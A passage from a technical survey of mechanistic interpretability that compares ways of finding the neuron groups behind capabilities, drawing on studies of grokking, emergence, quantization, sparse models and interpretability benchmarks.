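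They then followed the final six or eight neurons back through training and compared them with the remaining neurons and with a random group of equal size. The three groups had similar average norms until shortly before the jump, when the final group's norms started to grow rapidly. The final group also became able to reproduce the network's predictions on its own, while the remaining neurons became worse at this. Merrill and colleagues conclude that two largely separate sub-networks compete, a dense one that controls the early predictions and a sparse one that takes over.

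The growth is partly a result of selection, because the researchers chose these neurons for their large final weights. The timing and the predictions are better evidence. Merrill and colleagues think the growth probably causes the jump, but they show only that the two coincide.

For this task, a group of neurons found before the jump would not explain the capability afterwards. A sub-network contrast that used the training examples would find the dense sub-network, which already answers them all correctly. But the dense sub-network may do more than memorize. In another experiment, networks learning addition could already solve some new sums before the jump, about as many as they could get by swapping the numbers in sums they had memorized.

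### One structure behind several tasks

Grokking may be a poor guide to emergence in language models. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, point out that grokking involves memorizing a fixed training set, whereas researchers usually study emergence in models that rarely see the same example twice. They trained a small language model on an endless supply of new sentences from an artificial language. The sentences follow a grammar, and each of the language's 900 entities can appear only with certain properties, so a man can walk but a telephone can't. The model had to write sentences, unscramble them, and build them from given words.

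The model learned the grammar in about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. The loss, a smooth measure, dropped at the same time. Soon afterwards, the model improved at unscrambling and at building sentences from given words. Much later, it began to recognise valid pairs of entities and descriptions that had not appeared together in training.

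Lubana and colleagues explain this last step with percolation theory, which describes how separate clusters in a network join up as links are added. They link an entity to a property when the two have appeared in the same sentence. Suppose the model has seen that a man can walk, that a man can be stoic, and that a lawyer can walk. A path then leads from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic", so the model could infer that a lawyer can be stoic. With few links, most such paths are missing. For E entities and K properties, a large connected cluster forms at about

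√(E × K) links

Each of the language's ten classes has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so about 400 of a class's 162,000 possible pairs would be enough. The formula implies that with four times as many properties, the jump should come after twice as much training. The model's ability to choose valid descriptions followed this rule, but the training it needed to unscramble sentences with descriptions grew roughly as the number of properties to the power of 1.5, or eightfold for four times as many properties. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this.

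The percolation model describes the training data and the model's behaviour, not its neurons. But if several tasks improve together because they need the same structure, the neurons for that structure should matter to all of them. Comparing neuron activity between two of these tasks would tend to miss those neurons, as it would with the addition neurons that also serve calendar questions. Havlík cites a related claim by Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt), memory and linguistic knowledge. If they are right, a group of neurons that seems to support a new ability may actually support in-context learning.

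### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

A language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, even when particular abilities seem to appear suddenly. To explain both, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that models learn indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. In their account, models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and larger models learn more quanta.

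In the simplest version, each prediction needs one quantum, and learning it lowers the loss on that prediction from b to a. Then

average loss = a + (b − a) × share of predictions whose quantum is missing

For example, suppose three quanta serve 50, 30 and 20 percent of predictions, with b = 2 and a = 0. The average loss starts at 2 and falls to 1, then 0.4, then 0 as the model learns them. With thousands of quanta, the steps are too small to see. If the k-th quantum serves a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), the removable loss shrinks roughly as n^−α after n quanta, which matches the smooth power laws researchers have measured.

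Under the model, a capability should improve abruptly if it depends on one quantum, or on several that the network learns at about the same time. It should improve gradually if it depends on quanta with very different frequencies. Michaud and colleagues suggest researchers could forecast a capability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text.

The researchers first tested the idea on 500 parity problems, each with its own frequency in the training data. Small networks learned each problem abruptly at its own scale, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had designed the data to have the structure the idea requires.

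The evidence from language is more mixed. In Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings), the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. This fits the theory if most predictions use several quanta, though Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. The sharp drops could also be noise, since there was only one training run for each model size.

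### Clustering predictions by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta in a real model by clustering its predictions instead of its neurons. For each prediction, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight. If two predictions rely on the same part of the model, the same weights should have large gradients for both. In a model with four weights, for example, the gradients (3, 4, 0, 0) and (6, 8, 0, 0) point in the same direction and suggest a shared mechanism, while (0, 0, 1, 2) suggests a different one.

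The method takes a lot of computing power, so "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" used only the smallest Pythia model and 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly with a probability above about 90 percent. It applied spectral clustering to group tokens whose gradients had similar directions. Many of the 400 clusters made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, usually for what looked like a coherent reason. But predictions of the same token may have similar gradients even when the predictions come from different mechanisms.

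A cluster is a list of places in a text, so it doesn't show which neurons were involved. Researchers could look for weights with consistently large gradients across a cluster and ablate them, but Michaud and colleagues present the clusters only as examples of skills for further study.

The clusters are also ambiguous. The method assigns each prediction to one cluster, although the scaling results suggest that most predictions would need several quanta; Michaud and colleagues hoped that predictions with very low loss would be simpler. They also had no principled way to choose the number of clusters, so they tried many values and compared the distribution of cluster sizes with their theory. On a logarithmic plot of size against rank, the theory predicted a slope of −1.08, and they measured about −1.24. They consider these slopes consistent because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

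On the parity problems, where the correct groups are known, the slope should have been −1.4 but came out at about −1.1. This error of 0.3 is larger than the gap between theory and measurement in the language model, so the language model comparison is only a weak test of the theory.

### Neurons for "who did what"

If larger models keep the quanta of smaller models and add new ones, a neuron group in a small model should have a counterpart in a larger one. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) provides some evidence on this from a study of how models identify semantic roles, such as who performed an action (the agent) and when it happened (the time). Performance improved gradually with model size, so the results concern how neuron groups change with scale, not an abrupt gain.

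The researchers trained four models with 0.4 to 57 million parameters outside the embeddings. In each, they identified the main patterns of variation in neuron activity, kept those that separated the roles, and selected the neurons that contributed most to them. They then set the selected neurons' weights to zero, fine-tuned the model to answer questions about roles, and tested it. For GPT-2 and Pythia, they trained only a small output layer and ablated the neurons afterwards, without further training. The table shows how ablating the agent neurons changed the score on questions about agents.

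| Models | Parameters (millions) | Change in points, smallest model first |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for the study | 0.4, 3.2, 19, 57 | −2.9, −1.9, +1.9, +14.4 |
| GPT-2 | 124, 355 | −9.4, −0.8 |
| Pythia | 70, 160, 410 | −8.3, −1.5, +0.5 |

Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that agent neurons help small models but interfere in larger ones. The evidence for interference comes only from the first row, where each figure is from a single run. The study's percentages are consistent with a test of 500 questions, of which 104 concern agents. If so, the changes in the three smaller models amount to two or three questions each. The 14.4-point gain is harder to dismiss, but it started from a score of only 9.6. A model of the same size scored 65.8 across all roles in the study's main experiment, so a poor fine-tuning run could explain part of the gain.

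The other two rows are more reliable because they average five runs and include random controls, which changed the score by at most 0.4 points. In these models, the effect fades to about zero but doesn't reverse. Ablating time neurons, by contrast, lowered the score on questions about time in all four of the study's own models, and the drop was bigger in the larger GPT-2 model (3.9 points) than in the smaller one (0.5).

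The fading may occur because larger models have more neurons that can stand in for the ablated ones. The selection rule may also find a smaller part of the relevant group in larger models, because it takes at most 20 neurons per layer. That is 3.9 percent of a layer in the smallest of the study's own models but only 0.65 percent in the largest. The researchers selected neurons separately in each model, so the fading is a difference between neurons chosen by the same rule rather than a change in any particular neuron.

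Griffiths and Musolesi also ablated whole attention and MLP blocks and interpreted the results as a shift towards more distributed processing. The number of blocks accounting for 80 percent of the total effect rose from 2.3 of 4 in the smallest model to 21.3 of 48 in the larger GPT-2. But as a share of all blocks, it fell from 58 to 44 percent, which could equally mean that processing became more concentrated. Consistent with that reading, Bair and colleagues reported that capabilities became more localized in attention heads as models grew.

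### Suppressing single-purpose neurons

Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, propose using a difference between small and large models to produce emergence. In six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they found that neurons were less monosemantic (devoted to a single feature) in the larger models. They suggest that this decline is a key reason larger models perform better, so suppressing monosemantic neurons during training should help a smaller model.

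To find these neurons cheaply, they score each activation z by

(z − average activation)² / variance

which is high when a neuron is far from its usual level. During training, they penalise the highest 2 percent of scores in the two middle layers. The score doesn't directly measure whether a neuron has a single meaning, although it was higher for neurons that a separate method had identified as monosemantic. They also apply the penalty to the output of whole transformer blocks, so the units they suppress are entries in the residual stream, not the hidden units of an MLP.

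The experiments used models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, trained for a tenth of the usual number of steps. On three sets of science and common-sense questions, the method raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 4.7 percent relative to ordinary training. Without examples in the prompt, dropout raised the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy by 1.7 percent, as much as the method did. On the easier questions from one of the same sources, the method lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons.

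These improvements are small at each size, and none is abrupt. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet fully validated the method's potential to induce emergence. One could test this directly by taking an ability that normally appears at a known model size and checking whether suppression makes it appear in a smaller model. Larger models may also have fewer single-purpose neurons as a result of whatever makes them better, in which case removing such neurons from a small model would not reproduce the cause.

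### Before and after the gain

Sub-network contrast doesn't work before a capability exists. If a model scores 5 percent on a test and a fully ablated model scores 4 percent, no group can be responsible for more than one point. A group that scores 4.5 percent on its own restores half the difference, but that result would probably be noise. A smooth measure that fits the task, such as accuracy per step, can reveal any earlier progress. But when a model is still guessing at every step, contrast can't identify the neurons that will later matter.

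Clustering doesn't require the capability to be present, so it can be applied at any checkpoint, but clusters found at one checkpoint may not persist to the next. In Merrill and colleagues' networks, the norms of the final six or eight neurons didn't indicate their future role until shortly before the jump, so clustering by norm would not have separated them from the rest before then. Other measures of similarity might have separated them earlier, but a group that looks coherent at that stage could equally belong to the dense sub-network that will soon stop determining the model's output.

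Within a single training run, researchers can follow the same neurons from one checkpoint to the next. They can select a group after the gain and trace it backwards, or select a new group at each checkpoint and measure how much the groups overlap. Tracing backwards shows when the final group took over but misses neurons that supported an earlier version of the capability. Selecting a new group each time could find them. Neuron 500 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 500 in a separately trained model, so across such models researchers can compare only what the groups do, using the same test, a similar starting score and the same share of neurons ablated.

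## Checking the methods against known answers and each other

No study seems to have run a sub-network contrast and a clustering method on the same model and capability, so any comparison of the two families has to rely on indirect evidence. The closest case is addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons by starting from the task, and Shilov and colleagues found eight without starting from a task. The two studies used different tests, so the difference in neuron counts doesn't show which approach is better.

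Some of that evidence comes from networks that researchers built to work in a known way, so they can check directly whether a method found the right neurons. In an ordinary language model, they can check a group only by ablating it or its complement, and a wrong group sometimes passes that test.

### Transformers with a known circuit

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns readable code into transformer weights. Researchers know which attention heads and MLP blocks carry out each step of the program, so they can check whether a localization method finds the right ones. But compiled transformers are very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled transformer's weights and activations are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. A method that works on compiled transformers may therefore fail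 on trained ones.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained more realistic transformers to follow 85 compiled programs and a simplified version of GPT-2's name-copying circuit. Suppose a program doubles a number and adds 1, and head A is supposed to do the doubling. Given 3, the program computes 6 and outputs 7. Replacing the 6 with 10, the value it would compute for 5, changes the output to 11. Training penalises the transformer if it doesn't also output 11 when head A's activation on 5 replaces its activation on 3. Training also penalises any change in the output when the researchers swap the activation of a part that has no role in the program. Without this second penalty, some unused parts still affected the output.

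Gupta and colleagues tested several localization methods on 16 of the programs. One was ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters. It recovered the circuits significantly better than a trained mask over heads and MLP blocks (p ≈ 0.0004). Attribution patching was competitive with ACDC when it used integrated gradients but did poorly without them. The mask's result fits the concern that mask training can build its own solution. However, ACDC worked on individual connections while the mask covered whole heads and blocks, so ACDC's lead may come from its finer units.

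These transformers are still easier to analyse than language models. Each performs a single task, so it has too few features to show superposition. Training also discourages backups, because a backup that repaired the output after a swap would count as an error. The known answer covers only whole heads and MLP blocks, so it can't show whether a method would find the right neurons within a block.

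### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared localization methods on a transformer with a known name-copying circuit and on four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tested the language models on name copying, arithmetic, school science questions and multiple-choice questions about colours.

Each method ranks a model's connections by importance. The researchers keep the top 0.1 percent, then 0.2 percent, and so on up to all of them, replacing the rest with activations from an altered prompt. At each size they compute the faithfulness f, the same ratio that Arora and colleagues used for sufficiency, with logit difference as the score. They summarise the results in two ways:

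CPR = average of f over circuit sizes

CMD = average of |1 − f| over circuit sizes

A high CPR means that the circuits favour the right answer, and a low CMD means that they behave like the whole model. If circuits with less than a tenth of the connections recover half of the model's preference for the right answer, and larger ones recover all of it, CPR is 0.95 and CMD is 0.05. If the larger circuits instead had twice the whole model's preference for the right answer, perhaps because they left out connections that reduce it, CPR would rise to 1.85 but CMD would worsen to 0.95.

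The table gives the score on the known circuit and the CMD for three combinations of language model and task. The known-circuit score is the probability that a connection inside the circuit ranks above one outside it.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, names (lower is better) | Qwen 0.5B, names (lower is better) | Qwen 0.5B, colours (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
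| Ablating each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Trained mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching on whole heads and blocks | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
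| Similarity of connected parts' vectors | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Across all models and tasks, integrated gradients over inputs had the best average on both CMD and CPR. The trained mask and integrated gradients over activations came close on CMD, but the mask needs too much memory for the larger models and the activation version takes longer to run. Methods that selected whole heads and blocks did much worse, because keeping one head means keeping all its outgoing connections.

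It is surprising that ablating each connection separately didn't come first, because this method measures exactly what attribution estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They had to use fewer examples because the method is slow, and the effects of single connections don't always predict what happens when many are missing. But the mask is trained on many connections at once, and it didn't come first either.

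A method can also do well at reproducing a model's behaviour but badly at finding its actual circuit, or the reverse. Separate ablation gave the best circuits for GPT-2's name copying but did worse than chance at ranking the known circuit. The similarity method, which makes no interventions, did as well on the known circuit as integrated gradients over inputs, but its circuits reproduced the language models' behaviour poorly. The known circuit comes from one small network, so small differences between methods in that column may not mean much.

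Arad, Belinkov and colleagues reported new results on the same benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (November 2025). One team averaged the scores of several methods and raised CPR for GPT-2's name copying from 1.85, with integrated gradients over inputs, to 2.43. At 2.43, the team's circuits preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as the whole model did, so they are better evidence of which parts help than of how the model normally works. Another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign across resamples of the data. Its CMD scores matched or slightly beat the earlier ones in most cases, but on the colour questions in Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner" and that the best method depends on the metric.

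The benchmark also tests methods for finding where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If a method has found the right place, copying what is stored there from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. In the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, this worked 58 percent of the time with a trained mask over single entries of the residual stream, 55 percent with a mask over sparse autoencoder features, and 65 percent with directions learned for this task. The autoencoder's features had no advantage over single entries, but the benchmark didn't compare either with hidden units of the MLP. Two newer methods that learn nonlinear features often scored even higher, though Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods can find variables that the model doesn't contain.

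Neither InterpBench nor this benchmark evaluates a clustering method, so the scores compare only ways of starting from a capability.

### Clusters created by training

Researchers can check clustering against known groups in a recurrent network, which processes its input over time. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) trained networks of 40 neurons to remember two independent bits. Brief pulses switched each bit on or off, and the network had to hold both states until the next pulse.

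Before training, the researchers divided the neurons into two halves. They then penalised the mutual information between the halves, a measure of how much the activity of one reveals about the other. To see whether each half had specialised in one bit, they computed

separation = |sum over half 1 of (c₁ − c₂) + sum over half 2 of (c₂ − c₁)| / sum over all neurons of (c₁ + c₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are the sizes of a neuron's correlations with the outputs for the two bits. The score is 1 if each half follows only its own bit and 0 if both halves follow both bits equally.

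The average separation was 0.623 with the penalty and 0.072 without it, but all 20 networks in each condition learned the task. A network can therefore solve a task that seems to require two groups of neurons without dividing into the groups a researcher expects.

A low score alone doesn't prove that there were no clusters. Suppose neurons 1 and 3 follow one bit and neurons 2 and 4 the other. These are perfect clusters, but if the preset halves are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the separation is 0. Better evidence is that most neurons responded to both bits in the no-penalty network that the researchers plotted.

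On another task, separating two mixed signals, Tomoda and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm on the correlations between neurons without giving it the halves. On a scale where 1 means identical groups, its clusters agreed with the halves at 0.926 on average with the penalty and 0.018 without. So clustering by activity can recover groups that training has made nearly independent, which is about the easiest case for it. The low score without the penalty shows only that any clusters did not match the halves.

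The result depends on whether the researcher clusters neurons by their weights or their activity. In ten of the 20 memory networks trained with the penalty, the weights showed no clear division into the two halves. In the example that Tomoda and colleagues examined, one half performed nearly all the computation and the other produced mostly noise, an arrangement that also satisfies the penalty. In the other ten networks, the division appeared in the activity within the first 300 training steps and more gradually in the weights. A researcher clustering by weights could therefore miss groups that had already formed in the activity.

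### Skills that share neurons

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked how far researchers can separate one skill from the rest of a network. They used parity problems, in which the answer depends on whether an odd number of the relevant task bits are 1. Control bits in the input indicate which task bits are relevant. In one experiment, four simple problems each used four task bits, and a combined problem used all 16.

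Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the simple and combined problems together, and 27 learned the combined problem within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined problem alone did. The researchers suggest that the successful networks first compute the four simple parities and then combine the results, so they never have to learn the parity of 16 bits directly.

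If so, the combined skill depends on the neurons behind the simple ones, and ablating them would damage the combined skill and the simple ones alike. A contrast could then look unselective even if it had found the right group. Neurons that already support the simple skills may also remain part of the new one, unlike in the case Merrill and colleagues studied, where the neurons in control before the jump lost their role afterwards.

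In another experiment, networks learned two unrelated families of problems, each with three simple problems and a fourth that combined them. The researchers ablated one neuron at a time, measured the change in loss on the first family's combined problem, and removed the neurons that had the least effect. Performance fell quickly, possibly in part because this ranking can underrate neurons that substitute for each other. After 1,000 more training steps, too few to learn the problem from scratch, the networks recovered some of the lost performance.

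Removing as many neurons as the first family could tolerate should have destroyed the second if the two used separate neurons, but often it didn't. A little retraining also restored some of the second family's combined skill. Entanglement varied greatly between random starting points, so a clean separation in one trained network is weak evidence that another will separate cleanly.

Michaud and colleagues then trained the networks further on the first family's combined problem while minimising

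loss + λ × sum over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

The penalty is smaller when large weights belong to the same neuron. Two weights of 3 and 4 give a penalty of √(9 + 16) = 5 if they belong to one neuron, but 3 + 4 = 7 if they belong to two neurons with no other weights. Training therefore concentrates the skill in a few neurons. After this training, the researchers could remove more neurons without harming the first skill, and brief retraining no longer restored the second.

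This is useful for building a specialised network, but the extra training moves the skill, so the remaining neurons don't show where the skill was in the original network.

### Models that are easier to divide

OpenAI's researchers imposed a similar constraint during training in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced most of their language models' weights to zero, which left each neuron with few connections, and looked for the smallest circuits that could perform a set of simple tasks. On average, these were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in ordinary models with a similar pre-training loss. The circuits passed a test of necessity as well as sufficiency, because ablating their few parts severely damaged performance.

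A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually. This was not true of the dense comparison models, including a small Pythia model. In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

These results suggest that neuron groups are hard to find partly because of how models are trained, not only because of the methods. They don't make it easier to divide an existing model. As a partial solution, the OpenAI researchers propose training a sparse model jointly with "bridges", linear maps that convert between its activations and those of an existing dense model. A circuit found in the sparse model would still need testing in the dense one.

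### Whole heads and single neurons

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, October 2026) gives a more direct check on the choice of unit of analysis. The researchers gave five Qwen and Gemma models a record containing a website's domain name and IP address, then asked for one of the two, so the models only had to copy the answer from the prompt. The researchers looked for the responsible attention heads, then for the responsible "neurons" within them, meaning single entries of a head's output vector.

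They selected heads by ablation and by copying activations between prompts, then dropped those that also mattered for unrelated questions or responded to network vocabulary alone. This left one to nine heads in each model. A classifier trained on those heads' outputs was 99.5 to 100 percent accurate at recognising prompts that required the model to copy from a record.

Kadir and colleagues then ranked the entries within the selected heads both by the damage from ablating each entry and by information gain, which measures how much an entry's activation reveals about whether the prompt asks for network information or for the answer to a sum. Comparing these rankings tests whether ablation and activity select the same neurons. It does not compare the two families, because both rankings start from the capability.

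The table compares the top entry from the ablation ranking with the full set of selected heads. Each score is the chance that the classifier ranks a prompt requiring retrieval above one that doesn't, and guessing would score 0.5. On the original data, the full set scored 1.000 in every model. The researchers didn't retrain the classifiers for the new data, which paired internet address records from another source with trivia questions.

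| Model | Top entries of the two rankings | One entry, original data | One entry, new data | All selected heads, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same entry | 1.000 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same head, different entry | 0.665 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Same head, different entry | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same head, different entry | 0.969 | 0.463 | 0.971 |

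The two rankings agreed on the top entry in only one model. Even there, the entry that had separated the original prompts perfectly did barely better than chance on the new ones. In three models, a single entry scored below chance on the new data, so its relation to the task had partly reversed. In Qwen3-8B, the top entry did no better on the original data than randomly chosen entries, although the head it came from worked perfectly.

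The whole heads are clearly the better basis for a detector, but a good detector doesn't have to consist of parts the model needs. When Kadir and colleagues replaced the selected heads' final outputs with those from a question about the website's category, the probability of the right answer fell by about 10 percent in one model, 2 percent in another and almost nothing in the other three. Copying the heads' outputs in the opposite direction did make the right answer more likely in all five models. The heads therefore carry the answer, but other parts can apparently supply it without them. (The models were almost certain of the answer, which may hide some loss in its logit.)

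An alternative search for heads, which ablated growing groups instead of single heads, supports the same conclusion. Its results shared only three to five heads with the original list of 20, but removing either set was equally damaging, which would make sense if the heads were interchangeable.

High accuracy also hid the fact that, before the final filter, the detectors flagged every question that asked for an address, even when the prompt contained no record. The filter fixed this in the Qwen models but not in the Gemma models, where the detectors still responded to the wording of the question. Across the five models and ten handwritten examples, the detectors flagged all 25 cases they should have, but also 13 of the 25 they shouldn't have.

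### The two families side by side

The table collects the evidence on both families. "Capability first" covers trained masks, ablation searches and comparisons of activity between tasks, while "neurons first" covers clustering by weights, activity or attribution.

| | Capability first | Neurons first |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher must specify | A test of the capability, control inputs or a second task, and an ablation method | A measure of similarity, a number of groups or a resolution, and usually a large set of inputs |
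| Cost | Low for comparing activity, high for mask training or many ablations; each capability needs a new search | One large search can cover many behaviours, but each group still needs its own ablation tests |
| Typical false positive | A sub-network that mask training built, or neurons that every task needs | Neurons that respond to the same text but don't affect the answer |
| Control for false positives | Train the mask on a network with random weights; test the group on unrelated tasks | Ablate the group and compare the damage with that from random or shuffled groups |
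| Typical false negative | A substitute for a neuron already in the group, or neurons that the control task also uses | Neurons with a different part in the same task, or neurons already assigned to another group |
| Control for false negatives | Run the complement; repeat the search with new starting points and other control tasks | Allow groups to overlap; repeat with similarity of effects instead of activity |
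| Joint effects | Ablating neurons singly misses substitutes; a small sufficient mask keeps neurons that work only together but drops substitutes | Similar activity groups substitutes together but can separate neurons that work only together |
| Control for joint effects | Test every on–off combination of a suspected pair; ablate candidates again after removing the group | Ablate combinations of clusters as well as single clusters |
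| Abrupt gains | Can't identify the group while the model is still guessing; an all-or-nothing score can exaggerate later changes | Can run before the gain, but the clusters may not persist or support the new capability |
| Control for abrupt gains | Repeat the ablations at several checkpoints, scoring individual steps as well as whole answers | Follow the same neurons between checkpoints and repeat the ablations after the gain |
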